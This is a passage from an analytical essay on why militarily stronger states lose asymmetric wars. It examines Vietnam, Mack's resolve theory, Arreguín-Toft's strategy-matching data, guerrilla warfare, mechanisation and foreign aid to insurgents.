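Fear of China was a major reason American ground forces never invaded the North. In 1950 American-led troops had overrun most of North Korea before a Chinese army drove them out. In 1965 Chinese leaders let Washington know through intermediaries that they would fight if the Americans invaded North Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson also kept American bombers away from the Chinese border. Even if China had stayed out, an invasion might not have ended the war. Mueller thinks it could have led to a guerrilla war across all of Indochina,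 like the one France had lost.

Events in 1972 help to separate the effects of two limits on American escalation, fear of China and lack of support at home. By then President Richard Nixon had visited Beijing and worried much less about Chinese intervention. He mined the North's main harbour and sent heavy bombers over Hanoi, which Johnson had not done. But he did not send ground troops back, and American politics would hardly have allowed him to.

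### The search for a breaking point

The Americans hoped to punish North Vietnam until it gave up the fight in the South. Operation Rolling Thunder, their bombing campaign against the North, ran from March 1965 until the autumn of 1968. Mueller quotes a 1965 CIA assessment that Hanoi would probably change course, at least for a time, if it came under damaging attack and saw no hope of an early victory or of outlasting the United States. In mid-1965 McNaughton put the chance of success by 1968 at fifty-fifty, and at the end of the year Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, gave the same odds for early 1967.

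The bombing wrecked much of the North's small industrial base, but its army got most of its weapons from the Soviet Union and China. The CIA estimated that each dollar of damage cost the United States $6.60 in 1965 and $9.60 in 1966. Hanoi sent more men south as the campaign went on and refused to accept a permanent division of the country. The North Vietnamese also became good at repairs. American aircraft destroyed the Thanh Hoa bridge in May 1972, after years of trying, but it was carrying traffic again by July, and there was also a bypass 200 yards away.

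American commanders measured progress in the ground war by counting enemy bodies. The official total for 1965–74 was 950,765 communist soldiers killed, against 46,498 Americans and 220,357 South Vietnamese. The count of communist dead was almost certainly too high, because officers had an incentive to exaggerate and some of the bodies were civilians. In a former officer's survey of American generals who had commanded in the war, 61% of respondents thought the count was often inflated and 26% thought it was reasonably accurate. Defence Department analysts compared the count with captured documents and concluded that it was at least 30% too high.

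Mueller settled on 500,000 to 600,000 communist battle deaths, about the number that Vo Nguyen Giap, the North Vietnamese commander, had accepted in a 1969 interview, with six years of war still to come. A Vietnamese government count is broadly consistent with this. RemNote's *Vietnam War*, a set of study notes and so not a strong source, gives the count as 849,018 military deaths for 1955–75, 30–40% of them outside combat. That leaves roughly 510,000 to 590,000 combat deaths, though over a longer period.

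Mueller divided the deaths by 20 million people, made up of the North's population and about four million southerners he assumed were on its side, and got a death rate of 2.5–3%. He compared this with estimates by the political scientists David Singer and Melvin Small for 100 international wars since 1816. Hardly any of the hundreds of participants had lost as much as 2%. The table gives some of his comparisons. The rates for South Vietnam and for the United States in Vietnam are official deaths divided by population.

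| Belligerent | War | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union | Second World War | 4.4% each |
| France | First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese communists | Vietnam, 1965–74 | 2.5–3% |
| South Vietnam | Vietnam, 1965–74 | 1.6–2.2% |
| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% |
| United States | Second World War | 0.3% |
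| United States | Vietnam, 1965–74 | 0.02% |

The Vietnamese communists lost people at more than a hundred times the American rate and kept fighting. Mueller concludes that American planners made a reasonable mistake in expecting them to stop, because almost any other enemy would have given up sooner.

That conclusion calls for caution because the Vietnamese losses were spread over ten years, while Japan suffered its losses in less than four. Per year of war, Japan's loss rate was about 0.4% and the Vietnamese communists' was 0.3% or less. A country can also replace more of its losses in a long war, because more boys reach military age. Defence Department analysts had warned that the North could not run out of young men at the rate it was losing them.

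The other reason is that South Vietnam also lost an extraordinary share of its people. The lower figure in the table divides its deaths by the whole southern population, and the higher one excludes from that population the four million people Mueller counts with the communists. The true rate was probably higher still. Mueller thought the South Vietnamese figures fairly accurate, but *The War in Numbers* (2025), a chapter in the *Cambridge History of the Vietnam War*, reports that the American command discovered in late 1967 that it had been seriously understating South Vietnamese combat deaths for at least two years. Both Vietnamese sides bore losses that few countries have matched, and South Vietnam still lost the war, so a high tolerance for losses cannot fully explain who won.

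Mueller found it puzzling that Hanoi would accept such heavy losses for something "far from central" to its survival as a state. Richard Betts and Frederick Brown disputed this in comments published with Mueller's article. Hanoi regarded the South as part of its own country, so unification may have been close to an absolute goal. Brown argued that it defined the North's national purpose. Mueller agreed that Hanoi valued unification very highly, but insisted that it always had the option of retreating to the North and trying again later. He seems right that Hanoi had that option. But Hanoi behaved as if its survival were directly in danger, even though for most of the war it was not, so threats to survival are a poor measure of stakes.

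### Tet, public opinion and the American exit

At the end of January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam. They hoped to bring down the government in Saigon and set off a general uprising, but failed at both. About 30,000 of them died in battle. The offensive crippled the southern communist forces, known as the Viet Cong, and from then on North Vietnamese regulars did most of the large-scale fighting.

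The communists lost the Tet offensive on the ground, but Mack calls it a major strategic defeat for the United States because of its effect in Washington. Military commanders asked for roughly 200,000 more troops, and for the first time the government refused such a request. Johnson cut back the bombing and announced that he would not stand for re-election.

Support for the war had been falling well before Tet. In October 1967, slightly more Americans told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake than said it had not. Mueller (1984), in *Reflections on the Vietnam Antiwar Movement*, compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars and found that support fell in the same way in both wars as American casualties rose. Vietnam became less popular than Korea only after its casualties had far exceeded Korea's. In his original study, support fell by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold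 increase in casualties. The result fits Mack's claim that a limited war loses support as losses grow, and it casts doubt on the popular idea that television made Vietnam a special case.

It is less clear how strongly public opinion constrained the government. The war went on for almost five years after Tet, and in 1972 Nixon won a landslide against a candidate who promised to get out at once. But by then Nixon had removed much of what people objected to. *Selected Statistics on the Vietnam War, With a Few from Iraq* lists 537,000 American troops in Vietnam at the end of 1968 and 24,000 at the end of 1972. Enemy action killed 14,592 Americans in 1968 and 300 in 1972. Nixon could continue the war only by handing most of the fighting to the South Vietnamese, which is roughly what Mack's theory would predict.

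In the spring of 1972, with most American troops gone, North Vietnam invaded the South with 14 divisions, 26 independent regiments and 200 tanks. South Vietnamese troops and American air power stopped the offensive, killing somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 of the invaders. Nixon bombed Hanoi heavily that December, and the United States and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement in January 1973. The Americans left, but northern units stayed in the South.

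Some American officers later claimed that the December bombing had all but won the war and that Washington had thrown the victory away. Mueller found little evidence for this. One admiral based this claim partly on an American prisoner's memory that the raids had made his guards turn pale. Brown thought that Hanoi would not have signed if it had been required to withdraw its troops from the South. Betts wrote that both sides had compromised, but that Hanoi had changed only its timetable. American demands had clearly shrunk, since the United States had gone to war to secure a non-communist South Vietnam and left while an enemy army was still inside the country.

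Nixon had secretly promised the South Vietnamese government that he would retaliate if the North broke the agreement, but Congress banned further military operations in Indochina and in 1974 cut aid to the South. The South Vietnamese army had copied American methods, which use a lot of ammunition, and it began to run short. Early in 1975 the North launched another conventional offensive. The South's government ordered a retreat that turned into a rout, and northern tanks entered Saigon on 30 April.

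Mack's theory explains the American withdrawal much better than the fall of Saigon. The southern government was fighting for its survival, and Betts judged that its stake in the war was comparable to Hanoi's. After the Americans left, North Vietnam still had to defeat an enemy that could not withdraw, and it did so with tanks and artillery.

### Three objections to Mack

Arreguín-Toft accepts that political vulnerability helps explain why strong states lose, but he disputes Mack's account of where it comes from. He argues that a state's power is a poor guide to its resolve, because strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Before the Boer War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, and India on the sea route round the Cape, so they had to deny independence to two small inland republics. The idea that one communist victory would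 lead to others had a similar effect on American policy in Vietnam. The Wilson Quarterly describes Johnson as a most reluctant warrior, but says he never suggested in 1964 that defeat would be acceptable.

Mack's argument partly answers this. He claimed that the beliefs of the war's opponents at home would matter more in the long run, not that governments would see the war as unimportant, so Johnson's resolve is compatible with his theory. He also wrote that strong interests short of survival would slow a withdrawal. But once the theory allows a safe country to care intensely about a distant war, the power gap no longer predicts how much it will care. I think "a poor guide" is about right, and that this is the most damaging of the objections.

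Arreguín-Toft's next objection is that pressure at home takes time to build, and Mack's theory does not explain why some wars last long enough for this to happen while others end in weeks. Mack suggested that guerrilla methods prolong a war, but Arreguín-Toft answers that weak sides do not always use them, and that some who do still lose quickly. This makes the theory incomplete but not wrong, since it describes what a long war does to a strong state without explaining why the war is long.

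The remaining objection is that if a large power gap always produced low resolve, the weaker side's success rate should have stayed roughly constant, but in Arreguín-Toft's data it rose from each half-century to the next. Mack could reply that most early colonial wars ended too quickly for opposition to form. He mentions the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22 as exceptions, where long and bitter resistance did produce opposition in Britain. Long wars may therefore have provoked opposition at home in earlier periods too, and what changed may be how long weak forces could hold out, but this doesn't explain why they became able to hold out longer.

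Greater resolve also seems to be a limited advantage. Steven Rosen, whose work Mueller cites, studied 40 international wars and found that the stronger side still had about 60 to 40 odds of winning when it was less willing to tolerate losses.

### Aims that force alone cannot achieve

In *War Aims and War Outcomes*, Sullivan (2007) argues that very powerful states often fail to achieve even limited objectives against much weaker opponents because some objectives depend on the enemy's compliance. An army can seize territory or remove a government by force, but it can't change an enemy's behaviour unless the enemy decides to comply. When that is the aim, the enemy's resolve matters more and the strong state is more likely to underestimate what winning will require.

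Sullivan tested this on military interventions by the major powers since the Second World War. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a profile of her research, gives the main estimates from a 2008 follow-up article. Interventions with aims that brute force could achieve lasted 15 months on average, and 75% succeeded. Those that depended on the target's compliance averaged 36 months, and fewer than half achieved their main political objective.

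This offers a reason some wars end quickly that does not depend on the size of the power gap. It also shows why limited aims can be harder to achieve than ambitious ones. The United States wanted Hanoi to stop fighting in the South, and only Hanoi could decide to do that. Still, the averages do not prove that the type of aim caused the difference. Strong states may choose coercion where conquest looks too difficult, in which case those wars would have been hard whatever the aim.

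### Japan's wager in 1941

Japan went to war in 1941 counting on limited American resolve. American GDP was more than five times Japan's, and the United States made more than ten times as much steel. The American population was less than twice Japan's, and Japan had at least as many men under arms, so the war would not count as asymmetric by Arreguín-Toft's measure. But Japan's leaders knew they could not match American industry in a long war.

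Japan's leaders also thought that time was running out. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off the oil that the Japanese navy depended on, and it wanted Japan to withdraw from China before supplies resumed. In November Japan's leaders adopted a plan to seize the oil and other resources of South-East Asia, defend them behind a ring of island bases, and help Germany defeat Britain. They expected the United States, left on its own and facing a costly advance across the Pacific, to lose the will to continue, and they had no plan to occupy Washington.

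Japan had a precedent from 1904, when it attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur without declaring war. The following year Russia, facing a revolution at home, made peace while it still had large forces in the field. It was also plausible that Americans in 1941 had little desire to fight over South-East Asia.

But the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December killed about 2,400 Americans, and Congress declared war the next day with a single dissenting vote. Although Japan's aims were limited, President Franklin Roosevelt announced in January 1943 that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender.

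Japan could not have invaded the American mainland, so the first step of Mack's argument held, but the United States still mobilised on a huge scale. Mack allowed that a popular "holy war" might be an exception, but set the possibility aside as irrelevant to his cases. The Pacific War was close to such a war. Americans were also fighting Germany and saw the two enemies as a single threat to their security, which a defender of Mack could cite, but the United States still demanded Japan's unconditional surrender after Germany's defeat in May 1945.

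The United States lost about 0.3% of its population in battle in the Second World War, roughly twelve times its rate in Vietnam, without abandoning its aims. Americans still grew weary of the war, and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, later remarked that a democracy could not fight a Seven Years' War. By 1945 Japan's generals were again counting on this weariness, hoping that heavy American losses in an invasion of the home islands would win them better terms.

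North Vietnam never attacked American territory, and Washington never demanded its surrender. Mueller thought Hanoi always had the option of retreating. Japan, by contrast, raised the stakes for the United States by attacking Pearl Harbor. Washington then demanded Japan's surrender, so Japan could not have ended the war by giving up its conquests. It surrendered in August 1945, and the American-led occupation lasted until 1952.

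## Guerrilla warfare and the choice of a different kind of fight

Mack's theory applies only if the weaker side can avoid defeat for years. Japan could not, because it fought a conventional naval war against an enemy that could outbuild it. Guerrillas try to last longer by raiding and ambushing the enemy in small groups and avoiding pitched battles. Mao Zedong, whose guerrillas took over China, advised them to "avoid the solid, attack the hollow". Some guerrilla movements have beaten great powers, but many have failed. Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on whether the two sides fight in the same way, an idea he calls the strategic interaction thesis.

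### Four combinations of strategy

A direct strategy attacks the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by destroying its army or seizing its cities, while an indirect strategy attacks its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare, which makes the enemy lose soldiers, supplies and, above all, time. The stronger side's is barbarism, Arreguín-Toft's term for the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by killing, torturing or imprisoning civilians. He also counts most strategic bombing as barbarism.

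To keep the theory simple, he assumes that the stronger side is the attacker. That leaves four combinations, with these predicted winners:

| | Weaker side defends directly | Weaker side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side attacks directly | Stronger side | Weaker side |
| Stronger side uses barbarism | Weaker side | Stronger side |

When two regular armies fight, both sides agree on what counts as defeat, such as a destroyed army or a captured capital. Nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage, so it should win quickly. But a regular army has trouble finding guerrillas, and it tends to hurt civilians while it searches, which brings the guerrillas more recruits.

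Bombing civilians is also a slow way to break a country that defends itself conventionally, and it can stiffen resistance, as German bombing did in London. Barbarism is more effective against guerrillas, because they depend on civilians for food, information and replacements. The two matched combinations should therefore favour the stronger side, and the two mismatched ones should favour the weaker side.

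A mismatch leads to the stronger side's defeat by prolonging the war. A much stronger side expects an easy victory, so a delay embarrasses its leaders. They can escalate, which makes the war more expensive, or carry on and look incompetent. They may also turn to barbarism to spare their own soldiers, which risks a scandal at home or intervention from abroad. The political vulnerability that Mack described then leads to defeat. Arreguín-Toft's theory includes Mack's but limits it to wars that take longer than the stronger side expected.

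Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four contests that ran at roughly the same time. The United States lost the bombing campaign against the North, which he classes as barbarism against a direct defence. It won the big battles between regular units. It lost when its regular troops hunted guerrillas in the South with artillery and air support, but did better with the Phoenix programme, which singled out Viet Cong leaders and killed many of them. He counts Phoenix as a mild form of barbarism. North Vietnam had one force for regular battles and another for guerrilla war, so it could shift its effort between them. The American army had trained to fight the Soviet Union in Europe and found it much harder to change.

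### Matched and mismatched wars since 1800

In Arreguín-Toft's data, stronger sides won 76% of matched wars, while weaker sides won 63% of mismatched ones. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Even weaker sides with no outside support were three times as likely to win mismatched wars as matched ones. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69 years for matched wars.

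The article's appendix lists each war's outcome and whether the strategies matched. Only 22 wars are mismatched, and the weaker side succeeded in 14 of those. With so few wars, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The stronger side failed to win 35 of the 146 matched wars with a known outcome, so most of the weaker side's 49 successes came in wars where the theory predicts it will lose.

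| Wars beginning | Weaker-side successes in matched wars | Weaker-side successes in mismatched wars |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1950 | 23 of 116 (20%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| 1950 or later | 12 of 30 (40%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Whole period | 35 of 146 (24%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |

(As in the rest of this dataset, "success" includes stalemates.)

On these counts, Arreguín-Toft's thesis explains little of why weaker sides have done better over time. He argues that mismatches became more common after 1945 because the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built armies for fast mechanised war against similar armies, while movements in Algeria, Vietnam, Cuba and elsewhere copied Mao. Mismatches did become more common, rising from 11% of the wars with a strategy code before 1950 to 21% afterwards. But that shift alone would have raised the weaker side's success rate only from 23% to 26%. It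 actually rose to 50%, mostly because weaker sides did better in both matched and mismatched wars.

Of the weaker side's 12 successes in matched wars since 1950, four were stalemates, such as Korea, and two were Israel's wars of 1967 and 1973. Regular armies fought each other in both of Israel's wars, so under the theory the side with fewer people and soldiers should have lost. Israel won the 1967 war in six days, so delay can't explain that victory.

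The other six are Algeria, Cyprus, Vietnam, Eritrea, Afghanistan and Chechnya, where guerrillas did much of the fighting. A war can count as matched either because both sides fought directly or because the stronger side used barbarism against guerrillas, and the appendix doesn't distinguish the two. Algeria was presumably the second kind, since the French army used torture. France should then have won, but it left. Arreguín-Toft answers that barbarism can win the fighting and lose the political contest, but his theory was supposed to predict who wins the war.

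The appendix seems to list Vietnam incorrectly as a matched war. In a footnote, he says he coded it as mismatched because the fight between American regulars and southern guerrillas was, on balance, decisive. The published percentages fit the appendix, so the error may have carried over into the results. Correcting it would strengthen the thesis slightly, with the weaker side winning 15 of 23 mismatched wars and 34 of 145 matched ones.

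Wars in which the strategies changed are harder to classify. Arreguín-Toft found 29 of these and coded each by its last phase. The Murid War, Russia's conquest of the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, therefore counts as matched, although it lasted from 1830 to 1859 and matched wars should be short under his theory. This rule means that a stronger side that struggles for decades before finding a method that works can count as evidence for the theory. Arreguín-Toft thinks the rule biases the results against his theory, because it hides the stronger side's earlier failures. When he coded each phase separately, the link between strategy and outcome was stronger, with weaker sides winning 23% of matched phases and 78% of mismatched ones. But deciding who won a phase of a war takes even more judgement than deciding who won the war.

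### Whether strategy is the cause

Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book reports almost the same percentages, and in it he claims that the pattern holds regardless of regime type and weapons technology. Mark Souva, a political scientist who reviewed the book in 2007, was not persuaded that Arreguín-Toft had ruled out regime type, because a proper test would compare the regimes on both sides. Souva also objected that states do not choose strategies at random. Geography, technology, regime type and the leader's character all affect the choice, and they may affect the outcome too. For example, a democracy may be less willing to use barbarism, in which case part of the effect attributed to its strategy is due to its being a democracy.

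Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, raised a similar objection. They argued that Arreguín-Toft's simple comparison of percentages cannot control for terrain, regime type or differences in the power ratio, so a side's strategy may just reflect what kind of side it is. They also thought that he should not have pooled conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, because the causes of victory may differ between them.

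Terrain is probably the most serious of these problems. A movement with mountains to hide in and villagers who will feed it is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, but it might also have done fairly well with another strategy. Not every country with these advantages chooses guerrilla warfare. After Prussia and its allies beat its main armies in 1870, France still had rough country and a sympathetic population. French leaders seriously considered a guerrilla war, but surrendered rather than lose Paris.

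The correlation seems sound, because weaker sides did more than twice as well in mismatched wars as in matched ones. It supports a modest version of the thesis, that a weaker side improves its odds if it can avoid the kind of battle its enemy is built for. It does not show that a mismatch is necessary, or that choosing one would rescue a side that could not sustain it.

### How often guerrillas win

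Souva also noted that Arreguín-Toft reports results only for the combinations of strategies, so it is impossible to tell how often guerrilla warfare itself fails. Lyall and Wilson's data help here because guerrillas fought in all 286 wars they cover, from 1800 to 2005. Before the First World War, great powers defeated the guerrillas in nearly 81% of cases, and other states did so in 80%. After it, the figures fell to 40% and 33%. Lyall and Wilson count a state as winning if it destroys the insurgency or ends the war without making concessions, so the remaining cases include compromises as well as outright guerrilla victories.

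Guerrilla warfare failed about four times in five in the nineteenth century. It later succeeded more often, and Lyall and Wilson think this was because of the way states equipped their armies.

Until the First World War, most armies bought, requisitioned or stole much of their food from people near the fighting. This brought soldiers into constant contact with the local population. They learned who held power in a district, who hated whom and who might collaborate, so they could reward or punish particular people. Mechanised armies need fuel and spare parts that a village can't supply. They bring these from far away, live on large bases and have fewer infantry to send on patrol. Lyall and Wilson call the resulting lack of local knowledge "information starvation". An army that can't tell guerrillas from bystanders is as likely to hurt one as the other, and people may decide that they are safer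 with the guerrillas.

They dated the change to November 1917, when the British army combined tanks, aircraft and artillery at the battle of Cambrai. They also compared armies within the later period, to check that the result didn't just reflect other differences between the two centuries. They ranked states by the number of soldiers per armoured or other combat vehicle in the year before the war. The least mechanised quarter had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised quarter had between 11 and 108. Moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter reduced a state's estimated chance of victory by about 50% (95% confidence interval: 7% to 89%).

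That interval is wide, and some of the others make little sense if taken literally. The estimated fall in the chance of victory from the earlier era to the later one is 89%, with an interval that extends to 155%, though a chance can't fall by more than 100%. These results are more convincing about the direction of the effects than about their size.

Lyall and Wilson also found that after 1918, foreign occupiers had an estimated 59% lower chance of victory than other states. This fits Mack's point about unequal stakes, though Lyall and Wilson treat occupation as a rough sign of nationalism. A state's share of world power was associated with victory in guerrilla wars before 1918 but not afterwards.

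MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, attributes the change in insurgents' success to colonial rule's loss of legitimacy rather than to how armies are built or how guerrillas fight. Treaties and international law had supported colonial rule in the nineteenth century, but it later lost its legitimacy, and MacDonald found that colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose to insurgents after 1918. Armies acquired more vehicles over the same decades, so the apparent effect of mechanisation could partly reflect this political change. Lyall and Wilson's control for foreign occupation deals with some of the problem, but it records only whether the state was an outsider, not whether the rest of the world still accepted its right to rule.

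Another challenge comes from the war in Iraq, where Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared different types of American and British units as they rotated through the country. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, they concluded that the number of vehicles should not be judged apart from how a unit uses its troops. Vietnam offers some support for both views. American marines there lived in villages with local militia and patrolled outwards from them. Officials usually rated the hamlets they protected as more loyal than similar ones protected by mechanised army units. The marines had fewer vehicles, but they were also doing a different job.

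If either explanation is right, the guerrillas' advantage since 1918 depends partly on their enemies' weaknesses. A mechanised army that could identify guerrillas without villagers' help would not have the handicap that Lyall and Wilson describe.

### What guerrillas need, and how stronger sides have taken it away

Guerrillas need a sanctuary, a supportive population and an enemy unwilling to destroy that population. The sanctuary may be physical, such as a swamp, forest or mountain range, or political, such as a neighbouring country that the enemy will not invade. The Phoenix programme drove many Viet Cong out of their bases in South Vietnam, but they could retreat into Cambodia.

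High ground may help insurgents less than is commonly believed. Lyall and Wilson found no evidence that insurgents did better at higher elevations, either before or after 1918. But they measured terrain by the war zone's average altitude, which doesn't account for jungle, marsh or forest, so we can't infer much about concealment in general from their finding.

In the Murid War, the stronger side removed its enemy's physical cover. Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns in thick beech forest and disappeared before the Russians could respond. Their mountain strongholds could resist anything except heavy artillery, which the Russians could not move safely through the trees. So the Russian army felled thousands of trees, stripping most of Chechnya of its woods, and by 1859 its guns were close enough to reduce the strongholds to rubble. Resistance collapsed soon afterward.

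Arreguín-Toft presents this as a case of barbarism defeating guerrillas, arguing that deliberately destroying an enemy's natural environment breaks the laws of war. But felling trees to bring up artillery looks more like an attack on the enemy's capacity to fight, which is his definition of a direct strategy. In a footnote, he also lists the Murid War among eight conflicts whose outcome depended on conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties and shared power. The end of the Crimean War in 1856 had also freed Russian troops for the Caucasus. Deforestation was probably necessary for the Russian victory, but it is hard to say how much it contributed.

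The war also shows that delay does not always favour the weaker side. Russia kept fighting for 29 years and used the time to destroy the forest.

In the South African War of 1899–1902, the British removed the population. They captured Bloemfontein, the first of the two Boer capitals, in March 1900. The remaining Boer commanders met to decide whether to surrender or continue as guerrillas. Guerrilla war meant leaving their farms and families within reach of the British army. Opinion was closely divided, and trust in British decency was the deciding reason to fight on.

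The Boers had misjudged the British, who burned farms and moved women and children into camps to cut the guerrillas off from food and information. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps. The British had not planned these deaths. The camps caused bitter controversy in Britain, but the opposition did not force a withdrawal. The last Boer forces surrendered in May 1902.

Arreguín-Toft maintains that barbarism always backfires if the aim is lasting political control. South Africa partly supports this, since Britain gave the former republics self-government within about five years of defeating them. But "always" is too strong, because Russia still rules Chechnya despite repeated Chechen rebellions since 1859.

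His argument also assumes that the stronger side wants subjects to govern afterwards. An enemy prepared to destroy a population does not need to separate the guerrillas from it. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the German army killed most of the Herero people after they rebelled in 1904. In German East Africa, troops burned crops and villages to suppress the Maji Maji revolt of 1905–06, and the famine that followed killed far more people than the fighting. Both wars are among the eight in Arreguín-Toft's list that the stronger side won even though the strategies were mismatched.

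Lyall and Wilson warn that their data probably omit wars of this kind, particularly from the nineteenth century, because movements that states wiped out along with their societies left few records. If so, even the low recorded success rate of nineteenth-century guerrillas is somewhat too high, and the missing wars are those in which the stronger side showed the least restraint.

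## Supply from outside

Guerrillas can get food and information from villagers, but not artillery shells or anti-aircraft missiles. A weaker side without an arms industry has to buy these weapons, capture them or get them from a friendly state. If a friendly state sends enough, the weaker side is no longer weaker in practice, because it is also using part of another country's output.

The usual measures of strength leave out supply from outside. Arreguín-Toft included the allies that sent combat troops when he calculated a ratio of 53:1 for Vietnam, but he added nothing to the North's side for the Soviet and Chinese factories that armed it. In 1965 China had more than three times as many people as the United States and armed forces of about the same size. If China were counted in full, the United States would be the weaker side. China kept most of its resources at home, so counting all of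 them would overstate the North's strength, but leaving China out altogether makes the North look weaker than it was.

Supply is only one kind of outside help. A sanctuary across a border protects the forces the weaker side already has. A state that backs the weaker side can also threaten to join the war, which limits what the enemy dares to do even if that state never sends troops. The expedition that Britain and France promised Finland may have helped in this way, and fear of Chinese intervention helped to keep American ground forces out of North Vietnam.

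A movement can have one kind of help without the others. Communist guerrillas in Malaya in the 1950s could slip into Thailand but got no weapons there, and they lost. In Algeria, the French army finished an electrified and mined fence along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders in 1958. *External Support to Insurgencies* (Reider, 2014) cites estimates that the fence cut infiltration by as much as 90%. The rebels still had a sanctuary in Tunisia, and France left four years later even though its army had won most of the fighting.

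### Do supported insurgents win more often?

The strategist Jeffrey Record is the best-known advocate of outside help as an explanation. In *Beating Goliath* (2007), he reviewed eleven insurgent wars from 1775 onwards and concluded that outside help correlates with insurgent success more consistently than any other factor, though he did not claim that it was enough. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, he thought that weak sides seldom win, and that those that do almost always have some combination of stronger will, better strategy and foreign help.

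Record chose his cases mainly from wars that the weaker side won, which limits what they can show. If nearly all the winners had foreign help, it may have been necessary, or it may just be common among weaker belligerents. To judge, one would also need to know how many of the losers had it.

Reider gathers studies that do include losers. The most useful is RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, which covers 89 insurgencies. Among wars with a clear result, insurgents with a sanctuary won 23 of 52 (44%), while those without one won 3 of 22 (14%). Insurgents with a state sponsor won about two wars for each one they lost, but if the sponsor withdrew completely, they won one for every four they lost. Reider also reports that Lyall and Wilson found substantial outside support for insurgents cut a state's chance of victory by 87%, though their estimates of other effects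 were very imprecise.

Another study he cites, of 30 insurgencies, found that "tangible support" predicted every outcome correctly. It defined such support as the insurgents' ability to replace people, weapons, money and intelligence, and to find sanctuary. A side that can no longer replace its losses is already close to defeat, so the finding is nearly true by definition.

Reider concludes that the evidence for outside help is overwhelming. Lawrence, in *Third-Party Insurgencies*, disagrees. He directs the Dupuy Institute, which analyses historical data on war, and his count of 83 conflicts, most of them insurgencies since the Second World War, shows no correlation between the amount of outside support and the outcome. In two of the 83 the question of support did not apply. The others divide as follows:

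| Outside support | Conflicts | Insurgents won | Government or intervening force won | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly indigenous | 23 | 7 (30%) | 11 (48%) | 5 |
| Some | 44 | 18 (41%) | 20 (45%) | 6 |
| Considerable | 14 | 5 (36%) | 9 (64%) | 0 |

Lawrence got the same result for the 62 clear insurgencies that remained after he dropped the peacekeeping operations and interventions, and for the 36 of them fought against a foreign force. He points out that insurgents with considerable support lost more often than those with almost none. The insurgents with considerable support also won slightly more often, because none of their wars ended without a clear winner.

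With only 14 heavily supported insurgencies, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%, so these numbers can't rule out a real effect. They do make it hard to believe that foreign weapons usually decide such wars. Lawrence's count conflicts less with the RAND study than it seems to, because Lawrence compares amounts of support, while the largest differences in the RAND study concern sanctuary and the loss of a sponsor. A movement that has always been poor may cope better than one that built its army around foreign supplies and then lost them.

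Arreguín-Toft found that mismatched strategies helped weaker sides even when they had no outside support, so supply doesn't fully explain the effect of strategy either. But his comparison leaves out every supported side, so it can't show whether support would have improved the unsupported sides' chances.

A deeper problem with all these counts is that patrons often send the most aid to a side in trouble, which can hide the aid's effect. Suppose that, without aid, rebel movements doing well have a 40% chance of winning and those in trouble have a 20% chance. If patrons help only the movements in trouble and double their chances, both groups will win 40% of the time. A table of outcomes would then show no correlation between aid and victory, even though the aid had doubled the recipients' chances.

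The bias can also run the other way. Patrons may avoid lost causes, or abandon a movement because it is already losing, which would make the loss of support look more damaging than it was. Reider cites work by Idean Salehyan and two colleagues, who found that moderately strong rebel groups were more likely to get foreign support than very strong or very weak ones. Because there are biases in both directions, totals of wins and losses can't settle how much supply matters, and the timing of deliveries in particular wars is better evidence.

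### Soviet and Chinese aid to North Vietnam

China was arming North Vietnam well before American combat troops arrived, and its deliveries rose steeply once they were there. According to Chinese records used in Xiao and Zhang's *Reassessment of Beijing’s economic and military aid to Hanoi’s War, 1964–75*, China sent 80,500 firearms in 1964 and 220,767 in 1965. Deliveries of artillery pieces rose from 1,205 to 4,439, and of shells from 335,000 to 1.8 million.

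China also sent 320,000 soldiers to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, with up to 170,000 there at one time. That is about two-thirds as many as the North's entire armed forces in 1965. The Chinese troops manned anti-aircraft guns and repaired roads and railways, which released Vietnamese soldiers to fight in the South. This went beyond supply, although China kept its troops out of the ground war.

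The Soviet Union provided most of the expensive equipment, especially for air defence. Totals for the whole war are hard to find. CherriesWriter (2026), a personal blog and so a weak source, lists 2,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces, 5,000 anti-aircraft guns and 158 missile launchers. The CIA and DIA made a more careful estimate for the later years in *Communist Military and Economic Aid to North Vietnam, 1970-1974* (1975), though they warned that their figures for military aid had a wide margin of error. The figures below are in millions of dollars at the prices of the time.

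| Year | Soviet military aid | Chinese military aid | Economic aid from all communist states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 | 100 | 675–695 |
| 1971 | 190 | 120 | 695–720 |
| 1972 | 480 | 265 | 425–440 |
| 1973 | 210 | 115 | 575–605 |
| 1974 | 150 | 245 | 1,150–1,190 |

Military aid to North Vietnam more than doubled in 1972, when the North's spring invasion failed and American bombers returned. The agencies concluded that the year's deliveries replaced the North's combat losses. Without those replacements, North Vietnam could hardly have rebuilt its army for another offensive three years later, so the failure in 1972 doesn't show that the aid was ineffective.

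Military aid to North Vietnam fell after the ceasefire of January 1973, yet by the middle of 1974 the North had its most powerful force ever in the South. American aircraft had stopped bombing, so the North needed fewer air-defence missiles and lost less of what it received. The agencies sensibly concluded that the amount of aid over one or two years was a poor guide to what the North's army could do.

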